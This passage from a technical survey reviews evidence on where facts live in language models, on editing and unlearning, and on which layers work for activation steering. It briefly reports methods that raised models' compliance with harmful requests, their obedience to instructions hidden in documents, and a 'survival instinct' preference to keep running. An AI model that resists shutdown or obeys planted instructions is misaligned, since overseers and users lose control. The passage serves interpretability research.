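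They used the 28-layer GPT-J and 652 facts that it completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and MEMIT edits a few layers around it, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase that the false answer achieved:

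$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

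Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variance in the scores each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

In these figures, the choice of layer matters almost entirely because of the last layer. Among the other eight, it hardly affected the rewrite score. Hase and colleagues report the regressions' typical errors, which imply a total variance of about 0.10. Differences between layer averages of 96% and 100% can account for less than half a percent of that variance. For the choice of layer to explain 94.7%, the last layer must score close to zero, and the gap between it and the others must account for almost all of that share.

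ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and a change to the top layer at that position cannot reach the prediction. Editing the last layer therefore fails regardless of where the model stores the fact.

Scores near 100% also leave little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrases are a better test in this respect because success on them varied more within each layer, but adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance only from 27.9% to 30.3%.

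Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero. They also repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added just 0.2 percentage points for these facts, which suggests that the spread of most facts across the network does not fully explain why tracing failed.

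### Four other editing tasks

Tracing may be more informative for tasks other than replacing a fact, so Hase and colleagues tried four such tasks. They applied ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers to each, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, that tracing produced with any of these methods.

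| Task | Aim of the edit | Increase from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

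Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies tracing's design by giving the model a noisy subject and trying to bring back the true answer. Even for fact forcing, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early or middle layer.

The erasure task only requires an edit to lower the probability of "Spain" on a prompt, which it can do by blocking the answer while the fact remains in the weights. This may explain the small gain for erasure, which is the most surprising because erasing a fact seems to require knowing where it is.

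### Overriding a fact from many places

Editing any of the tested MLPs except the last can make the model give the false answer. An edited MLP can override a fact even if the model doesn't store the fact there. Hase and colleagues point out that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and suggest that a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute.

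A successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. If edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that hold a fact and 96% of the time at layers that do not, a success multiplies the odds that the layer holds the fact by only 1.03. The original conjecture that any middle MLP could store a fact also implies that one could write a fact into a layer that did not contain it.

The same problem arises with attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head and selected the 16 heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence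 that the selected heads control truthfulness.

The selected heads' advantage over random ones disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the interventions instead of computing them from averages. They trained a rank-1 weight update to favor truthful answers, restricting it so that its added vector could enter only through the chosen heads. Random sets of heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an update without the restriction. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found that five matched the unrestricted update, though none of those five had a high probe accuracy.

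The random heads had failed at first because of the vectors, not their location, although the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Choosing a steering layer by how well its activations separate two classes relies on the same kind of evidence as these probes, so the same objection applies.

### How an edit can work in an MLP that does not use the fact

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposes a mechanism in which an intervention can combine two kinds of direction in an MLP's hidden space. The hidden vector usually has several times as many dimensions as the MLP's output, so the second matrix must map many directions to zero. Activations along some of these directions may still differ between prompts. The second kind of direction would affect the output, but activations along it normally stay the same from prompt to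 prompt.

Suppose a hidden vector has two numbers and the output depends only on the second. The vector is $(4, 0)$ for a prompt about the Colosseum and $(0, 0)$ for one about the Eiffel Tower. The first number distinguishes the prompts, but only changing the second, which is zero for both, can change the output.

Now patch from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt, but only along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds

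$$\frac{4}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt 2} = (2, 2)$$

The second number is now 2, a value that neither prompt produced, and the output changes. Copying the whole vector $(4, 0)$ would not have changed the output. The patch created a new pathway through the MLP by using a difference that normally has no effect on the model's output.

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained such directions to replace one fact with another, for example to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The directions worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that the MLP's second matrix ignores, and patching the MLP's entire hidden vector had almost no effect. They also showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it could succeed in the same way even in an MLP that contributes nothing to the original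 fact.

Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which a smaller model has to complete a sentence with the correct name. They replaced an MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in its activations that changed the answer. Random weights store no knowledge of the task, so finding such a direction in an MLP does not show that the MLP stores that knowledge.

### What tracing and single-prompt tests leave out

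These findings don't invalidate causal tracing, because tracing measures where information is present during a normal run, while editing measures where a change takes effect. Hase and colleagues draw this distinction and credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also the best position for ROME.

A more serious objection is that changing the answer to one prompt is a weak test of an edit. Testing paraphrases is also limited, because they usually require the answer in the same format. For instance, editing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not update the model's answer to "The CEO of Apple is", and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* treats the two directions as separate facts.

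The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. Later layers tended to do better than early ones on this measure, contrary to the trend for the other scores. Combining the measures reduced the differences between layers and moved the best choice toward the middle.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits one after another to the same model and found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly affected facts they should have left alone. Models edited with ROME lost almost three times as many of their earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT.

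In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localizing a fact helps a change to it hold up, provided that the localization finds the right stage of the computation. They distinguish a lookup stage, in which MLPs add the fact to the residual stream at the subject's position, from an extraction stage, in which later components turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to pick out the extraction stage. Editing that stage may block one route to the answer but leave the fact available through other routes.

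The researchers' main test used athletes who each play one of three sports. They trained probes to read the sport from the activations at each layer, and treated the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly as the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned different parts of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

Editing the lookup MLPs was the only approach that carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the new answer's accuracy was more than 40% higher than with the other approaches. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. (With three sports to choose from, some of the 63% may be lucky guesses.)

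Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits based on tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence, because similar probes were used to choose the lookup layers.

The advantage did not appear in every test. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the different locations gave similar results. They also found that edits based on causal tracing did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing.

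### Removing knowledge from known locations

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or dangerous information, without retraining it from scratch. Location might matter more for unlearning than for editing, because an edit can override a fact by adding one new pathway, while unlearning has to change everything that stores the fact. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing methods barely alter the parameter vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress their use. Directly deleting those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

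Most such studies have to infer where the knowledge is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location in advance. They divided 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing set of synthetic personal data, into six groups and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on their profiles. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the data of three groups and keep the rest.

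Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods, and none concentrated its changes on the right weights. On a score where 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means no targeting, the best method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. It still made the 1-billion-parameter model forget email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the right weights.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other personal data and asked again, up to 200 times per person. Models trained with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for numerical data such as phone numbers. The two methods use different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference on email addresses. The chosen weights are scattered over nearly all layers, so the result supports finding the right weights rather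 than the right depth.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known places but reached a different conclusion. They inserted facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either its ordinary weights or a LoRA adapter. A localization score identified where the facts were stored almost perfectly. They then tried to remove each of 36 facts by changing the ordinary weights and, separately, by changing the adapter. They scored each attempt by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other abilities. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, but only 17 facts were stored in the place where removal worked better.

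Agreement of about one half is to be expected if each place held half the facts and one was almost always the better place to intervene. As in GPT-J, the general effectiveness of an intervention point mattered more than where the individual fact was stored. This does not contradict the LACUNA result, because Qian and colleagues scored forgetting and damage without trying to recover the facts by further training. A method can do well on their measure by suppressing a fact while leaving it in the weights.

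Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, likewise challenge the assumption that changing the parameters linked to a piece of knowledge effectively removes it. Qian and colleagues even found that, when they restricted unlearning to a small set of MLP weights in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, choosing the weights at random gave higher scores than choosing them by a storage measure, under both training objectives they tried.

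Depth can still affect how well unlearning works and how much it harms the model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) varied which layers of Llama-3.2-1B could change during unlearning. Changing four middle-to-late layers removed most of the target knowledge and left the model's utility score at 2.91, compared with 2.90 before unlearning. Changing four early layers removed much less and lowered the score to 2.05. Later layers may not be better for other behaviors, or even for inserting facts, where ROME and MEMIT work well at fairly early layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cautions that most editing research concerns simple factual associations, and that other kinds of learning may involve different layers.

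Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of changing them instead of by what they store. For each group of weights, they estimate to first order what the planned update would do, and compute

$$s = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to knowledge and behavior that should stay, and $e_N$ is the predicted effect on neutral text. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This resembles the gain at a layer, except that it also accounts for side effects.

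The ranking depends on the training objective. The sets of weights selected under two objectives shared only about 14% of their combined members, so a single map of where knowledge is stored could not have produced both. On the LACUNA data, a version of the method that could revise its selection during unlearning scored higher on average than the alternatives in all six comparisons under those two objectives. Under a third objective, several simpler selection methods did better, mainly because of their results on birth cities.

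## Which layers work for steering in practice

The most direct way to find a good steering layer is to steer at every layer and compare the results. The outcome of such a layer sweep can differ for the same model, depending on how the researcher builds the steering vectors, how strongly they apply them, and what they count as success.

### Seven behaviors in four models

Raj tested steering across the layers of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered seven behaviors, including survival instinct (preferring to keep running), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Each layer had its own difference-of-means vector for each behavior.

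To choose a layer, Raj first added the vector at each layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, and measured the difference between the two runs in the average probability of the answer showing the behavior. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one, and selected the layer where the largest increase and the largest decrease had the greatest sum. The table gives the selected layers, counting the first block as layer 0.

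| Behavior | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Mistral 7B (32) | Qwen2.5 7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The selected layers are 35 to 52% of the way through the first three models and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The choice of layer depended more on the model than on the behavior. Layer 13 was selected in 15 of the 21 searches in the 32-layer models and in none of the Qwen2.5 searches.

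Raj scaled the vectors at each layer to the average length of the seven behavior vectors at that layer. That average can be a large or small fraction of the stream's length, so a layer could appear to steer best partly because its vectors were long relative to the stream.

Another of Raj's experiments removes this difference by scaling every steering vector to one fifth of the residual stream's norm. Raj steered toward one behavior and measured the effect on the other six, at seven depths between a quarter and three quarters of the way through each model. The average effect was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. So even at equal relative strength, steering near the middle of the network had the largest effect on untargeted behaviors. A layer that responds strongly to the intended vector may also be one where steering changes other behaviors most.

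### Steering within a budget

A large behavioral shift is of little use if the model can no longer answer ordinary questions. Raj therefore computed a behavior-capability frontier, which gives the largest shift available for each permitted loss of ability. Raj measured ability by accuracy on the benchmarks MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

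Let $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ be the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at coefficient $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{LCB}$ the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient stays within a budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \;\geq\; -\varepsilon$$

If accuracy falls by 1 point on the worst benchmark and the interval extends down to −2.5 points, the coefficient stays within a 3-point budget but not a 1-point budget. Among the coefficients within budget, Raj chose the one that produced the largest shift in the intended direction, or zero if none helped.

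Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 searches per budget. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them. A setting passed if it still shifted the behavior and stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Searches that found a nonzero setting | Settings that survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
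| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a budget of a 1-point loss in accuracy, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behavior but only 9 stayed within the budget, so damage to other abilities was the main obstacle. Some of this apparent damage may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval extends to about −1 point, which is already the limit.

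Raj chose the layer before measuring any loss of ability, so the experiment could not show whether a neighboring layer with a slightly smaller effect would do much less damage. The frontier therefore applies only to the chosen layer, and a different layer may be best when only a small loss of ability is acceptable.

The budget also limits losses only on the measure used to set it. At the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had 64 questions, so the confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and by more where the push was longer relative to the stream.

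With a budget of 5 points, all seven behaviors moved in both directions in every model on the questions used for selection. On new questions, the shifts at the selected settings averaged about 0.17 in Llama 2 and 0.16 in Mistral, but only 0.09 in Llama 3.1 and 0.08 in Qwen2.5.

Sycophancy vectors carried over unevenly from one subject to another. Raj built vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa, using the same layer and coefficient. The answers moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

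In free writing, only sycophancy responded to steering in both directions. Some replies never ended, all of them from Llama 3.1. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering toward hallucination. Both settings had passed the 3-point budget when Raj selected them.

### Bands of layers that control many behaviors

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger sweep of 20 behaviors in seven models. It takes the behaviors from psychological questionnaires and turns them into concrete choices, such as whether to sort the groceries now or leave them in their bags. The steering vectors come from pairs of written rationales for the two options, averaged over all the tokens in each rationale.

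A shift counted only if fewer than 1% of the model's answers were unreadable. This rule was meant to exclude some early layers where steering seemed to have a large effect because pushing in one direction produced gibberish. The sweep used 20 questions per behavior, so a single unreadable answer was already 5%, and the rule in effect allowed none.

For five representative behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference between steering up and steering down was 82 to 89 percentage points around layers 8 to 12, and fell below 30 after layer 14. Steering worked best on the other behaviors in roughly the same layers. The best layer was about a quarter of the way through both Llama models, and 44 to 49% of the way through the two Gemma models. In Qwen2.5 it was deeper in the larger models, going from 41% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 51% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

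Liu and colleagues then fixed one layer per model and used vectors built from first-person choices. Averaged over models and behaviors, 21% of answers showed the targeted option without steering, 83% with positive steering and 10% with negative steering. The vectors also worked when the model advised a user or carried out a task, though the gap between positive and negative steering shrank from 80 percentage points for first-person choices to 67 for tasks.

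Two of these models also appear in Raj's sweep, with different results:

| Model | Best layers in Raj's sweep | Best layer in Liu and colleagues' sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 to 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17 to 19 | 11 |

In both sweeps, the best layers were deeper in Qwen than in Llama, but the layers themselves differed between the sweeps. Raj selected layer 16 for sycophancy in Llama 3.1, which is beyond the point where Liu and colleagues found little control over the behaviors they studied.

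The two studies differ in their interventions as well as in the behaviors they steer. Raj steers from the point where the answer begins, while Liu and colleagues also steer the prompt tokens. A change at a prompt position can reach the answer only through attention, and a change made at an earlier layer has more attention layers left to carry it. Liu and colleagues also scale every vector to length 1, so a given coefficient makes a smaller relative change deeper in the network. Neither study tested which of these differences affects which layer works best.

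Even at a fixed layer and strength, vectors that lead to the same choice can change the model in different ways. In the grocery example, Liu and colleagues compared the vector from rationales with one from final answers, both at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B. With either vector, the model chose to leave the groceries in their bags. It explained that this felt spontaneous and flexible, as intended, when steered with the rationale vector, but wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack when steered with the final-answer vector. If a sweep recorded only the choice, the two interventions would look equally successful.

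### Single answers and the logit lens

Middle layers work less well when the goal is to produce one particular word. Billa tried to turn "London" into "Paris" at the middle layer and failed. Billa also tested five families of short completions in Gemma-2-2B, including arithmetic, opposites and days of the week. In most of them, steering worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26.

Billa's results show why the common method of steering at the layer where a linear classifier is most accurate can fail. In Gemma-2-2B, a classifier trained on a layer's activations was more than 93% accurate at separating prompts with the target answer from the others at every layer, yet steering the early layers did not change the target's probability. The classifier can use any difference between the prompts, including differences that the later blocks do not turn into the answer.

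Billa proposes the logit lens instead, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to the state at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining blocks. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the right answer already ranks first. In Gemma-2-2B, this share was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24.

In four of the five families, steering at the layer with the highest lens score had at least 99.7% of the effect it had at the best layer. In the fifth, geography, the lens score was highest at layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. Three of the four successes used vectors built from only three, four and ten prompts with the target answer, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

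The lens also indicates whether steering is likely to work at any layer. Billa built 24 pairs of answer groups, such as two continents, with matching prompts. In five models, a pair's highest lens score across all layers predicted its largest steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from pairs where both the score and the effect are close to zero. Without those pairs, the correlation stays above 0.8 in the larger models but falls to about 0.5 in two smaller ones.

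Steering barely changed the probability of some answers at any layer. Steering between continents raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, while steering toward "odd" or "even" typically changed it by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied one of these parity vectors by the unembedding matrix, "odd" ranked 13,440th, so the vector hardly favored the word it was meant to produce. Steering gender also changed the target's probability by only 0.012, although gender's lens score was moderately high. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that leaves room for an increase of 0.6, so there must be another reason.

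This rule works for one-token answers. It would have worked poorly for the behaviors in Raj's sweep, which respond best to steering in the middle of the network, probably because later blocks have to turn a trait vector into words.

### Choosing by class separation or by spread

Two other rules use only the pairs of examples from which the researcher builds the vector. LayerNavigator, a method from 2025, scores each layer by adding two numbers:

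$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + W_\ell}$$

$D_\ell$ measures class separation. $B_\ell$ is the variation between the examples with the trait and those without it, and $W_\ell$ is the variation within each class, both measured along the steering vector. $C_\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. A layer scores well if the two classes are far apart and the differences within pairs align with the steering vector.

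*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed the PID controller) proposes scoring each layer by how widely the differences within pairs are spread. The method first rescales each coordinate of the activations to the same standard deviation. Each pair's difference is then a point in space, and the score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points. TopoSteer steers at the layer with the longest tree.

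The two rules can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose each activation is a single number and there are three pairs, whose differences are 3, 4 and 5 at one layer and 1, 4 and 7 at another. Both sets average 4, so the steering vector is the same. The shortest tree connecting the differences has length 2 at the first layer and 6 at the second, so TopoSteer ranks the second higher. Suppose also that $B=W=1$ at the first layer and that the variation within each class is three times as wide at the second. Then $W$ is 9 at the second layer and class separation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the class-separation rule ranks the first higher.

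Nguyen and colleagues prove this in general. If the class averages stay the same and all the individual deviations grow by a factor $\sigma$, then

$$\text{tree length} \;\propto\; \sigma, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + \sigma^2 W_\ell}$$

so one score rises whenever the other falls. The proof holds the rescaling of the coordinates fixed and covers only the separation term of LayerNavigator. It also does not establish which rule is better.

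There is reason to doubt that more spread helps. Shifting every point by the same amount leaves the tree unchanged, so the steering vector, which is the average difference, affects the tree's length only through the rescaling. A larger difference between the classes makes the rescaled tree shorter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that steering tends to work when the differences point in similar directions, which favors a term like $C_\ell$.

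Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules on six personality tasks with yes-or-no answers. The table shows the average probability of the targeted answer, in percent, when they steered at one layer with a coefficient of 1. The last column shows results for a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Class separation | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
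|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

A random layer did better than the one chosen by class separation in three of the five models. In the two largest Qwen models, all the layer choices scored within 0.7 points of each other and close to the unsteered result, so the choice of layer hardly mattered at this steering strength.

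Choosing layers at random sometimes also did as well as the more elaborate rules for steering two or three layers. In Qwen-3B, random choice beat ordinary TopoSteer with both two and three layers. In Qwen-7B, it beat every rule when the researchers added three vectors one at a time and recomputed the scores after each. It reached 86.8%, compared with 86.3% for LayerNavigator, the next best.

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie, but this count matches the unit-length variant. Ordinary TopoSteer won seven, tied one and lost seven. The variant discards the lengths of the differences, while the theorem is about a score that includes them, so the theorem cannot explain the largest gains, all of which came from the variant in Qwen-3B.

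One of those cases involved steering toward conscientiousness at three layers. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and scored 52%, while the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, close to the output, and scored 85%. The score was the probability of a one-word answer, which late layers can affect almost directly. It doesn't show whether steering at the same layers would make the model write more conscientiously.

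### Differences between prompts

All of these rules choose the same set of layers for every prompt. W2S instead trains a predictor to choose the layer for each input, using the results of steering at several candidate layers as training data. W2S-Multi extends this to several layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% on the same six tasks, compared with 78.9% for ordinary TopoSteer, but took about twice as long.

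W2S-Multi has no average advantage over the unit-length variant, whose results for one, two and three layers average 81.5% over the five models. The advantage disappears only because of Qwen-3B, where the variant scores about 76% and W2S-Multi 69%. W2S-Multi is ahead by 0.9 to 3.5 points in the other four models, so choosing the layers for each input probably helps, though the difference between a good and a bad fixed choice can be larger.

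Steering strength also needs to vary. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, with up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million replies. Another model sorted the replies into those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it coherently, and those that had become incoherent.

Only 11 to 23% of the replies were successes, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures are averages over all strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong for the concept. As strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell. The strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

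Formatting features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7 to 15%. Discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question, reached 13 to 30%, and personas and topics reached 13 to 27%. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well. But they varied the steering strength and not the layer, so formatting might respond better at another layer.

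They also tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a reply. After generating up to six tokens with steering, they ran the model on the same text without it. The difference between the two states at each layer shows how the injected vector has developed. One of the most useful measurements was

$$\cos\big(\tilde h_{\ell,t} - h_{\ell,t},\; v\big)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the steered state, $h$ the unsteered one and $v$ the steering vector. It is close to 1 if the change still points along the vector and falls as later blocks turn it elsewhere.

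A classifier based on such measurements recognized 87 to 93% of the replies that would become incoherent. It was worse at telling successful steering from steering that was too weak, and mistook 20 to 37% of the successes for weak steering. For difference-of-means vectors, its macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones.

The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the predictive information. No single layer dominated, and the direction of the change was more informative than its size. Fan and colleagues used the classifier to decide which strengths to try first for each prompt. Trying up to 20 strengths found a working one about 98% as often as trying all 45, and generated about a ninth as many tokens.

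Variation in the coefficient each prompt needs can make a layer look worse than it is. Suppose half the prompts can be steered only with coefficients between 1 and 2, and the other half only with coefficients between 3 and 4. A sweep that applies the same coefficient to every prompt succeeds on at most half of them, even though every prompt can be steered from that layer.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a steering vector more chances to derail them. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested four such models on six behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They tried only two or three layers per model. In the 32-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they tested layers 15, 20 and 25 and chose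 15 for its combination of strength and output quality.

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering failed for three behaviors and ruined almost every reply. In QwQ-32B, it had no effect on survival instinct.

Kortukov and colleagues still changed these behaviors without modifying the activations. The model wrote ten candidates for each next sentence. A probe used the model's internal state at the end of each candidate to estimate how likely the eventual answer was to show the behavior, and the method kept the candidate with the highest or lowest estimate. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the behavior.

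| Model and behavior | Selecting against it | No selection | Selecting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, complying with harmful requests | 3.3 | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, obeying hidden instructions | 58.0 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, seeking wealth | 6.3 | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| QwQ-32B, survival instinct | 19.7 | 41.0 | 70.0 |

Output quality generally did not drop, but 18% of the replies selected for wealth seeking did not follow the required format, and the percentages exclude them.

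The models could therefore produce all four behaviors more often or less often in text they had written themselves. Steering must have failed because of the vectors, the layers or the strengths.

The replies may have broken down because the steering was too strong. Kortukov and colleagues scaled each vector to the length of an average activation and tried multiples of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in both directions. Their weakest vector was therefore about half as long as an average activation, while Raj's comparison of depths used one fifth of the activation length.

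The vectors may also have been wrong for the task because they came from final answers, where the behavior has already happened. Probes trained on the same kind of data predicted the behavior poorly from earlier reasoning steps, while probes trained on the reasoning itself correctly identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time. The model seems to use different representations for what it is likely to do and what it has just done. Kortukov and colleagues used the better probes only to select sentences, so we don't know whether adding their directions to the stream would have worked.

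### What a failed sweep proves

If a sweep over all the layers finds no effect at one of them, it shows only that one method of constructing vectors failed there, at the strengths and positions tried and by the measure used. It does not show that the behavior cannot be reached from that layer. By Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, for any layer and any final state at the last position, some vector at that layer produces that state. An effect of exactly zero on a prediction therefore never means that no vector at that layer could change it.

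Billa claims that no steering method can work at a layer where even a nonlinear probe cannot recover the answer, but this goes further than the evidence. A probe measures what the model has already computed, while an intervention can insert something new. For example, Jiang and Haghtalab's search made GPT-2 produce chosen sentences by changing only its embeddings, before the model had computed anything.

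Steering that fails with one vector or position can succeed with another. Meral and colleagues succeeded when they trained their constant vectors instead of averaging activations, and Skifstad and colleagues succeeded when they steered at every position instead of only the last.

The gradient offers a check that does not depend on the recipe. To first order, the shortest vector that shifts a score by $\Delta$ at layer $\ell$ has length

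$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \nabla_{h_\ell}\, y\rVert}$$

where $\nabla_{h_\ell}\, y$ is the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to the state at that layer. If this length is far below that of the vector that failed in the sweep, the sweep has mainly found a poor direction. If even the shortest vector would have to be several times as long as the stream, the layer itself is a more likely cause, though the estimate is unreliable at such lengths and holds for only one prompt.

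A stronger test would train a vector at the layer, with a limit on its length and a penalty for damage to other abilities, and repeat the training from several starting points. One working vector would show that the behavior can be reached from that layer. Repeated failure would not prove that no such vector exists, but it would be good evidence that the behavior is out of practical reach from that layer within those limits. Ordinary sweeps cannot provide this evidence because they try only one precomputed vector per layer.

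## What a prompt alone can reach

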